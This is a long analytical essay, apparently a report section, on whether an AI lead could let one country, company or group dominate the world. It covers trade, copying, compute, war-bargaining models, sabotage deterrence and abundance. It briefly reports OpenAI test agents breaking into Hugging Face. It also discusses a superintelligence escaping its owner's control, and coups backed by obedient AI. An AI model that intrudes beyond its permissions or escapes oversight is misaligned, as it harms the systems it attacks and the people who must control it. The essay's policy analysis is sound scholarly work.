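Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the hyperbolic equation above and adds factors the equation omits, beginning with trade. If countries trade freely, the growth rate depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. America has about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other three-quarters, trading as one economy, would reach any growth explosion in a third of the time America would take. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start.

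Forethought thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. It reports that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar increase would bring America's share to about 70%. America already produces about a quarter of world output, and eight times that would exceed 100%, so the eightfold increase must apply to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain is only one precedent, and it started with a tiny share. But America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they wouldn't need an increase.

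But no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and without trade America would have to rediscover how to build them. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. Recovering would take about 1.6 doublings, or nineteen months for an economy that doubles every year and eleven days for one that doubles every week. A government that expected such growth might well accept the loss. It might also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that kept it ahead.

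Forethought is least sure how far copying would let other countries catch up with the leader. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century because they could adopt techniques that already existed. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help others reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and included a graph showing that it did better the longer it computed. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

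Robots and chips are even harder to keep secret, since a buyer can take one apart. The leader would also want to sell, because American AI could supply unlimited thinking but most of the world's workers, factories and mines are in other countries. Forethought describes American AI systems telling German workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. American companies would compete for this business, and banning it would make the country poorer and might send customers to China.

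Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks an American-led bloc is the most likely to try this, by extending current export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind.

In the discussion headed *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter on the post thinks copying would get much harder once AI systems do all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join an all-machine team. The commenter believes a head start of years, or perhaps months, could let even a small country outgrow all others, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

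That is plausible for spies, but it doesn't address buyers who reverse-engineer a robot. The argument also assumes that nobody cuts off trade, which a small country would depend on more than most. The leader could keep its best systems at home and sell the second-best, which might slow the followers a good deal, but it would give up part of the profit that was helping it grow.

A country might also convert a temporary lead into a permanent one by taking resources that nobody owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. The others will catch up once technology stops improving, but if the leading country has taken 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it will keep that share. Forethought doesn't know whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the resources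 in space. The others would have an obvious reason to prevent it.

### How far behind the followers are now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI systems, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. If capability doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader 1.5 times as capable, as the table above shows.

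The gap has not closed since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September 2026. According to figures that Xiaomi cited that month, its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 and two other Chinese models scored 45 and 44. Nobody can reliably convert these points into months. Companies test models for some time before releasing them, so public scores may understate how far ahead the leader is.

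Xiaomi's model also leads the open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, every other country can download them and have the same model. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese companies are shortening the lag for India and France as well as for themselves.

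The American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but others can train their own models on the answers these models give. In February 2026 Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, accused them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Theft could shorten the lag to almost nothing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), written for American policymakers, asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, though outsiders can't check this. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and thinks China has a clear path to competing for it unless American laboratories become much more secure. If both are right, a race might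 well produce two superintelligences in quick succession, leaving two well-armed rivals, which is the situation the old models were made for.

A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run them on. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data cover only a small part of the world's total, but America is probably well ahead. With identical software, five times the computing power would run five times as many machine researchers. Because they would duplicate some of one another's work, they would make progress only about 2.2 times as fast if λ in Ord's equation is 0.5. At that rate, a well-informed thief with fewer chips would fall behind again, but not very quickly.

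No one has yet made a lead in AI permanent. In an early pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the top of Artificial Analysis's index. The prediction may have been early, since machines don't yet do AI research by themselves. But so far the leaders have had to keep releasing new models to keep their position.

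### Software, factories and weapons

Most of these measurements concern software, which can improve much faster than the physical world. Forethought guesses that once AI matches people at most work, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. If that is right and AI software doubles in capability every fortnight, a country four months ahead would have software about 400 times as capable as its rival's, but its stock of factories would have grown only about 1.3-fold in that time.

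The leader in software may also start behind in factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world's total for that year, and about 34,000 in the United States. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about a hundred miles off the Chinese coast.

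With superior software and hardly any factories, the leader might break into its rival's computers, mislead its commanders, or find a weakness in its plans. Other items on the dominance doctrine's list need a great many factories, however good the leader's software is. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and billions of drones.

Better design can make up for smaller numbers, but the weapons have to be much better. In a simple model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916, where every weapon can aim at any enemy, a side's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs weapons nine times as effective to match its enemy, and one outnumbered ten to one needs weapons a hundred times as effective. Real wars are more complicated,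 and the formula doesn't apply to weapons that make the enemy's useless, as ironclads did to wooden ships. But a 400-fold lead in software doesn't automatically produce drones that are 400 times better, because they still need batteries and explosives.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, doubt that AI can grow without limit inside one country. They describe national AI power as depending on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A country with plenty of chips, for instance, grows quickly until it runs short of power stations, and then has to wait while it builds more. They expect S-shaped growth, fast at first and then levelling off, with imports delaying the slowdown. Their model is a set of diagrams without numbers, so it can't show whether growth would level off before or after one country gained an overwhelming advantage. It does show what rivals could withhold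 or attack.

An intelligence explosion in software would therefore be decisive on its own only if software could disarm the other side. Otherwise, the leader would have to spend months or years building, and its rivals could see the construction. During that period, the familiar models, above all the commitment problem, would describe the situation rather well.

### Who would do the ruling

The first power to arrive might not be a state. Grace distinguishes the size of a project from the size of the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, but very few of them had any say in where the bombs fell. She also notes that a company could sell versions of its AI to thousands of organizations. Its systems might then do most of the world's work without anyone having taken over, because the copies would serve organizations with different aims.

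Forethought thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It could then control nearly all of the world's thinking power, but it would still own hardly any of the world's machinery, which Forethought values at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion worth of machinery and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. If the machinery doubled only once a year, passing $400 trillion would take almost nine years, and the company could hardly keep its monopoly that long. Forethought at first thought monthly doubling unlikely, but later added that it had become more plausible, because the company might start building only after a software explosion had made its AI far better than humans.

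A government would have strong reasons to step in before then, and there is a precedent. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and ruled much of India for its shareholders. Parliament brought it under control in stages and took over its territories in 1858. The Company was vulnerable because it needed Parliament to renew its charter and, in a crisis, British troops to rescue it. An AI company also needs things a government can withhold, such as electricity, land and legal protection, but a government that already relied on the company's systems for tax collection and defence might hesitate to enforce the law against it.

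The winner could also be a small group inside the leading state. Today, anyone who seizes a government needs thousands of officials and soldiers to obey, and many of them may refuse. Forethought suggests that obedient AI systems could replace those people. A group that took power this way might be better placed to dominate the world than an elected government, because it could forbid the profitable sales that spread technology abroad. Other states would still be dealing with a great power, but they would have more reason to fear it.

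Even if one bloc outgrew everyone else, its sole rule might not last. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal shares of world output, fifty-one of whom form a trading bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. Twenty-six of the fifty-one could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Forethought replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, that its members might find a way to bind themselves, or that they might take the risk. It points out that a single country would not face the problem, because its government could stop any part from breaking away. An alliance has no such government, so if America and its allies outgrew China, each ally would have to wonder whether the larger part of the alliance would then break away and leave it behind.

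## Whether rivals would go to war or use threats to stop the leader

In those growth calculations, followers copy the leader, trade with it and fall behind, but never attack it. A real government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might strike while it was still strong enough, or threaten to. Scholars built models of great-power competition to explain such decisions, so the models may be most useful in the last few years before a singularity.

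### A promise that nobody can enforce

The commitment problem can lead to war even when neither side wants one and each knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and a lower probability p₂ in the second. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses c by fighting. Both states value a gain in the second period at d times the same gain today, where d is somewhat less than 1.

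To the declining state, fighting now is worth

p₁(1 + d) − c

To prevent this, the rising state can offer at most the entire prize in the first period. In the second it will be stronger, and will give its rival only what the rival could get by fighting then, which is p₂ − c. Waiting is therefore worth no more than

1 + d(p₂ − c)

and the declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than that.

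Suppose p₁ is 0.8, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1. Fighting now is then worth 1.42 to the declining state. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, waiting is worth at most 1.00, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.7, waiting can be worth up to 1.54, so the rising state can offer it enough to prevent war. The declining state attacks if p₂, its later chance of winning, is below about 0.57.

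The war leaves the declining state with 1.42 and the rising state with 0.28, and destroys 0.2. Both would prefer a deal that gave them 1.5 and 0.4. But that deal would require the rising state to leave its rival more than half the prize in the second period, when the rival could gain nothing by fighting for it, and no court or police force would make the rising state comply.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that a declining state may go to war without expecting its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival is stronger. A government that didn't believe the leader in AI planned to conquer anyone could therefore still go to war to keep it from gaining the power to dictate the terms of trade or settle every border dispute in its own favour.

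Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory runs into this difficulty. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he suggests waiting until America is clearly going to win and then offering China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on who else may build it. He hopes this would avoid last-ditch attempts at sabotage. But America would make this promise just as it gained the power to break it, and China would have to decide whether to attack before it could find out whether America would keep it.

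One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let a rival take territory to match their own gains. The leader in AI could give its rival copies of its best models or a share of its chips. That would reduce the rival's reason to attack, but the leader would give up much of its advantage.

### How fast is too fast

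Powell (2006) worked out a general condition for this kind of war. Each side can secure some amount of the prize by fighting. Because war is wasteful, the two amounts add up to less than the whole prize, and the sides can share the surplus if they keep the peace. Bargaining fails when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than that surplus in a single period.

In Fearon's own version, war causes a fixed, one-time loss while the prize lasts forever, so very patient states would fight over almost any lasting decline. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a share s of everything at stake. Patient states then fight if the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than s/(1 − s) in one period.

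| Share that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 |
| 25% | more than 33 |
| 40% | more than 67 |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

If war would destroy a quarter of what is at stake, a fall of seventy points in one period leads to war, but seven falls of ten points don't, because the rising state can compensate its rival a little at each step. A period is the time it takes to make a new offer and carry it out. Governments often need years to negotiate a treaty, so the entire shift could happen within one period if an intelligence explosion took six months. Machines might negotiate faster, but parliaments and generals would still have to accept the result.

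The bottom row of the table matters most to today's great powers. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy well over half of what either could hope to win. On Powell's assumptions, neither would start such a war, however quickly it was declining. A declining power might still attack if it believed it could keep the fighting limited.

A small attack might do little to solve the commitment problem, though. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard model never explains how fighting solves it; in the two-period example, the winner simply takes everything. A raid on a few data centres would leave the rival's engineers alive and its factories able to make more chips, so the attacker might face the same choice again in a year or two.

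### When states have attacked early

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon doubts that fear of decline caused the 1914 war by itself, though he thinks it made German leaders more willing to gamble. They feared Russia's growing army and so accepted a serious risk of war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way with Serbia.

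Hidden strength has also led to war. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If Japan had simply announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with a secret cyberweapon would have the same problem, since demonstrating the weapon would help its enemy fix the weakness it exploits. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could easily both expect to win.

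In the nuclear age, people have considered preventive war between great powers more often than they have fought one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive America to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require America to start the war at the best moment. Each time the United States held back, and both the Soviet Union and China built large arsenals.

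Governments have been more willing to use force against weaker countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. On this record, a middle power that set out to build a superintelligence alone would be in much greater danger of attack than the United States or China.

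### Sabotage as a deterrent

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think rivals can stop a bid for dominance without a war. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

A state racing to build a superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of the machine, and would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would find this fairly easy. Any government that tried for dominance would have to expect others to disable its project before completion. The researchers believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that the threat of being stopped could delay superintelligence without a lengthy treaty negotiation.

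Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on the developers' messages and devices. It might then covertly spoil a training run, corrupt the data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect missiles to be unnecessary, but they point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and saboteurs could interfere before it was finished.

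Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to keep the arrangement stable. Each government must know what its rivals are prepared to do and at what point, or it may mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments must also keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might ignore the threats, and put big data centres far from cities. They need some way to tell whether a data centre is being used to seek dominance or just to run a chatbot, through inspections if possible and espionage if not. Hendrycks and colleagues would also like an understanding that nobody will fortify their data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

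### Why the threat might not work

Rendall and colleagues cite several critics who question whether sabotage would work, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. The main objections are that rivals cannot easily observe progress in AI, that nobody has set a clear threshold for an attack, and that the attack may fail. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation have studied the risk of preventive attack.

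AI progress is harder to detect from afar than a nuclear test, which instruments can pick up from the other side of the world. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but not a new algorithm that makes the same chips ten times as useful. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies. They think a single unknown flaw in the software of iPhones, or of the office messaging service Slack, would be enough to watch most companies' projects. If they are right, a rival may also be able to steal what it sees, and might prefer copying the leader's model to destroying its chips.

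The threshold for acting against the leader is harder to set than it was for nuclear deterrence, where everyone could recognise an atomic explosion over a city. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems taking over AI research, but this happens gradually. Anthropic estimates that its models already lead about a quarter of its research, and it is hard to say at what percentage a rival should act. A rival that attacks too early might hit a harmless project, but if it waits too long, the AI might be able to defend itself.

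Sabotage has a mixed record even when it works technically. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as an example, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them within months and later enriched far more uranium than before. AI developers save copies of a model as it trains, so if they notice a problem, they lose only the work done since the last good copy.

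A state might not notice that a rival has sabotaged its AI training, because training is unpredictable enough for sabotage to look like bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it lets the rival do damage with little diplomatic fallout. But sabotage can't deter a state from trying again if the state thinks it was an accident.

In a crisis, a government might also make the opposite mistake and retaliate against a rival state for a cyberattack that the rival didn't order. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reported that it took about a week to find out that its own agents were probably responsible.

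The punishment may also be too small to deter the leader. Under mutual assured destruction, an aggressor risks losing everything, whereas with sabotage it mostly risks losing the project. Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and its leaders value world dominance at $100 trillion. The project is then worth attempting unless they think sabotage has more than a 99% chance of succeeding. Rivals could threaten harsher retaliation, but the project's leaders might not believe that a rival would start a wider war over a computing project.

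Sabotage by both sides might not change who is ahead. If America has five times as much computing power as China and each destroys four-fifths of what the other has, the ratio will still be five to one, though both will move more slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues would welcome the delay, but a Chinese government worried about its relative position might not think sabotage worth the risk.

These objections weaken the claim that the threat of sabotage will restrain every state, but they don't show that states will refrain from sabotage. A government that cannot deter its rival has more reason to attack, and it may do so even if it expects to delay the rival by only a year.

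### Whether superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence between the United States and China works only while each can still retaliate after a surprise attack. Aschenbrenner, as Amadori and colleagues quote him, expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage "even against nuclear deterrents". If he is right, the follower would lose its nuclear deterrent, and its power would fall by about as much as Powell's model allows.

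Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. It might make the oceans "transparent", so that missile submarines could no longer hide in them. It might find every mobile launcher on land, or direct a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles the rival still managed to launch. It could also confuse the rival's commanders with elaborate deceptions.

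Fearon disagrees, arguing in the 2025 RAND chapter discussed earlier that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. An attacker would need a nearly perfect defence against retaliation. If the victim launches 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, two get through on average, and the chance that none does is only 13%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, its defence must stop each one with a probability of about 99.95%.

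The victim can make this harder with cheap decoys such as balloons. In space, there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so both follow the same path. The defence must tell them apart or shoot at thousands of targets. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might supply the interceptors, but rivals would see the factories being built and have time to build more warheads and decoys.

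Submarines pose a similar problem for the attacker, because a single one can carry dozens of warheads. If five are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each, there is still about a 23% chance that at least one survives. A navy can also send out drones that imitate the sound of a submarine. It can choose patrol routes at random, like Fearon's general with his coin, so that the attacker has to detect each submarine and cannot predict its location.

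These calculations all assume that failures are independent. A cyberattack that knocked out the victim's whole command system would disable every missile at once, so improving each missile's odds of getting past an interceptor would not help. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden attack had already compromised its forces. A state could respond to this danger by letting machines order the launch if its leaders cannot. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It would preserve deterrence but increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

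Fearon's case seems strong if the leader is only a few months ahead in software, but weaker if it has had a decade of explosive growth to cover the oceans with sensors while its rivals stood still. Either way, the attacker would need enormous confidence to act, because nobody can rehearse disarming a nuclear power.

Fear could cause a war even if Fearon is right. In his 1995 paper, he describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. Two states are in the same position when each would gain a lot by striking first. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful settlement can hold. Powell shows that this is also a commitment problem, since a state that waits gives its enemy the chance to strike first. Leaders who wrongly believed that a rival's AI could find their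 submarines would be quick to attack in a crisis.

### Why the case for racing defeats itself

American advocates of a race to superintelligence often argue that China would otherwise get there first. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), this argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to ensure their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises for the sake of argument, and point out that China's government would then see an American project as a mortal threat. It would have good reason to attack the project before completion, gambling that the war would stay limited.

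The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China did not yet understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States could try to hide how close it was to superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman think its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal this. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States could not slow down for safety without risking losing.

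Better security could protect an American lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force. If Chinese spies can steal American results, China keeps pace and America gains little by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are among those who think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

Katzke and Futerman think the winner would be in danger even if nobody attacked. A machine able to overpower every foreign army could also overpower its owner's army if it escaped control. It would probably have had to improve extremely fast, since slower progress would have let rivals catch up or intervene, and that speed would have left little time to make it safe. If the machine did obey, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed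 to protect.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 rather than 2), and by racing if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0). In the simple arms race described earlier, each side did better by building the weapon, whatever the other did.

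Neither side needs to trust the other much to hold back. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. A president might well value victory that highly if he believed that his scientists could control a superintelligence and that China wouldn't dare attack.

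Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a frightened government might reason. In it, America believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back, with results just as bad for America. If America cares only about its own survival, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it could get the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, which is why being able to check on a rival matters so much. Their argument gives governments a good reason not to race, but governments can still convince themselves that they should.

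### Why governments might not attack

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility seriously but give several reasons to doubt it.

Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen one. Suppose, in the two-period example, that the declining state's chance of winning will drop from 0.8 to 0.1 if its rival builds a superintelligence and will stay at 0.8 otherwise. With the same costs as before, the declining state attacks only if its leaders think the chance that its rival will build one is above one in three. Few governments seem to think the chance is that high, but their views could change quickly, and Donald Trump has already proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

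Disbelief is a poor safeguard against war because it disappears once the evidence is strong. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be much more likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Leaders who had paid no attention until then would have to decide within weeks whether to attack, with little idea of what their rival could already do.

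The two countries closest to building a superintelligence also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over something that looks as harmless as a company training a computer program. But they recall that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in 1962 over the more obvious threat of missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

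A war over Taiwan is a more familiar possibility, and officers on both sides have been planning for one for decades. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from the island. China could damage the American AI programme by blockading Taiwan, without attacking any American data centres. The United States might then send its navy to break the blockade.

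## Whether abundance would leave nothing to fight over

If machines could build advanced chip factories anywhere within months, the United States and China would have one less reason to go to war over Taiwan. Some people who expect a singularity extend this argument to all resources. They think that once energy, goods and labour are cheap enough, no government will risk a war to take another country's share.

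### A thousand times as much for everyone

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts tiny machines that could assemble almost any object from cheap materials. Solar panels could power them, since the Earth receives nearly nine thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people now use. AI systems and robots would do the work, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests each person could have thousands of them as assistants.

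Eric Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, asks how the prospect of abundance would affect two rivals who each hold half of all resources. While the total is fixed, either can gain only at the other's expense. If the total is about to grow a thousandfold, a rival that keeps its half will have a thousand times its current resources, which is about ten doublings. If it took 90% instead, it would have 1,800 times its current resources, less than one doubling more.

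Counting in doublings makes sense if each extra dollar matters less the richer one is. If a failed grab would start a war that ended the growth and left the aggressor no richer than today, the grab would need a better than 92% chance of success to be worth trying. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about the United States and China. If cooperation is what brings the world safely to abundance, a smaller share of the result could be worth more than either country could expect from winning a contest.

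Drexler's argument depends on each doubling of wealth mattering less than the last, as he thinks it does for real people. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be eager to get $200,000, but would care much less whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. If a government instead valued every doubling equally, moving from half of everything to all of it would be worth one doubling however rich the world became. Drexler warns that his reasoning applies to a single decision made before the money arrives, and that a series of small decisions would be different. A government already 500 times richer than today's would probably take its wealth for granted and want the next doubling.

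World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, and the great powers competed throughout. Drexler can answer that no government ever had the prospect of all that growth at once. At 3.5% a year, his figure for normal world growth, a thousandfold increase takes two hundred years, but an intelligence explosion might make it happen within the period governments plan for. Governments would still have to believe beforehand that it was coming, and few seem to so far.

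### Three things a power might want

Whether more total resources make war less attractive depends on what a power wants them for. Suppose two powers share total resources R equally and the loser of a war would be left with nothing.

One kind of power has needs that it can almost satisfy, such as food, health and comfort. If it values holding an amount x at x/(x + 1), its satisfaction approaches 1 without reaching it. Going from half of the total resources, R, to all of them raises its satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.667 when R is 2, but only from 0.998 to 0.999 when R is 1,000.

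Another kind of government always wants more resources. It might want as many people as possible to live by its faith, for example, and every extra resource would support more believers. Its gain from taking everything is R/2, which grows with R.

A power might also want a positional good, whose value lies in having more than others. If the power cares only about its share of the total, going from half to all is worth the same whatever R is.

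The table compares how willing each power would be to fight. The cost of war is set so that all three need a 75% chance of victory when R is 2. That cost is half a unit of resources for the power that wants as much as possible, and a quarter of the value of total supremacy for the power that wants rank. The power with limited needs requires those odds even if war costs nothing extra.

| What the power wants | Gain from taking everything, R = 2 | Gain, R = 1,000 | Chance of victory it needs, R = 2 | Chance, R = 1,000 |
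|---|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy limited needs | 0.167 | 0.001 | 75% | 99.9% |
| As much as possible | 1 | 500 | 75% | just over 50% |
| A larger share than its rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |

Abundance makes a power with limited needs almost impossible to tempt into war and has no effect on one that wants rank. It makes a power that wants as much as possible more willing to fight, because victory would bring more while war would do no more damage than before. If the damage instead grew in step with the economy, that power would need the same odds of winning at any R, and if war destroyed half of everything, even certain victory would gain it nothing. A nuclear war might do that much damage, but a cyberattack that captured a rival's robot factories intact would not.

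Economists have some evidence about which of these descriptions fits people. They use an index of risk aversion that equals 1 for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that most people's index is above 1, and that American guidelines for judging public projects assume 1.4. At 1.4, a thousandfold rise in R cuts the gain from taking everything to about a sixteenth of what it was. This is encouraging, but the figure describes how people feel about their own spending money, and a general comparing missile forces may feel quite differently.

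### What great powers have fought for

The pseudonymous essay *Scarcity Causes All Wars and Violence* (Singularity Utopia, 2012) argues that every war is fought over land and its resources, whatever religion or ideology the fighters profess. If so, abundance would remove nearly every reason for war.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found almost the opposite in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (2013). He listed the wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states trying to become great powers, and judged why the states that started them had done so. Across 94 wars, he counted standing, meaning a state's rank and the respect it gets from others, as a motive 62 times, security 19 times, revenge 11 times and material interest only 8 times. He concludes that the usual theories misidentify the causes of war.

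These figures depend on one scholar's judgment of why leaders went to war, and leaders conceal their motives and often have more than one. A realist could classify many of the bids for standing as bids for security, since a state that others respect is less likely to be attacked. Even if Lebow overcounted standing by half, it would still be a far more common motive than material interest.

States want land for different reasons, so the many wars over territory don't necessarily contradict him. When Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, it gained iron ore and a stronger frontier, and the French resented the loss. In *Why Nations Fight*, Lebow treats revenge largely as an attempt to get even with states that had seized territory earlier. Cheap iron would have made the ore unimportant, but the French would still have resented losing the province. Russia already had more land than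 any other country when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Lebow's list of motives has no separate entry for ideology, and it begins in 1648, when the Thirty Years' War ended, so it leaves out the worst of Europe's religious wars. John Owen, in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), counts about two hundred occasions since 1510 when a state used force to change or preserve another country's form of government. A government that thinks its neighbours live under a wicked system will not be content just because it has plenty itself, and it may even use its new wealth to spread its beliefs.

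Morris agrees with Lebow about the importance of reputation. He told 80,000 Hours that people and other animals fight over food and territory, but most human violence comes from reputation, saving face and sexual competition. He attributes this to evolution, because an ancestor who lost face was less likely to have children. He has no idea whether intelligent machines would fight over reputation, though he doubts they would want land.

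Even a leader with no pride also has a practical reason to care about reputation. A government that gives in to one threat may face more, because others have learned that threats work. A government may therefore fight over a worthless island to protect its reputation for standing firm. Cheap resources would not prevent such a fight, because resources were not the reason for it.

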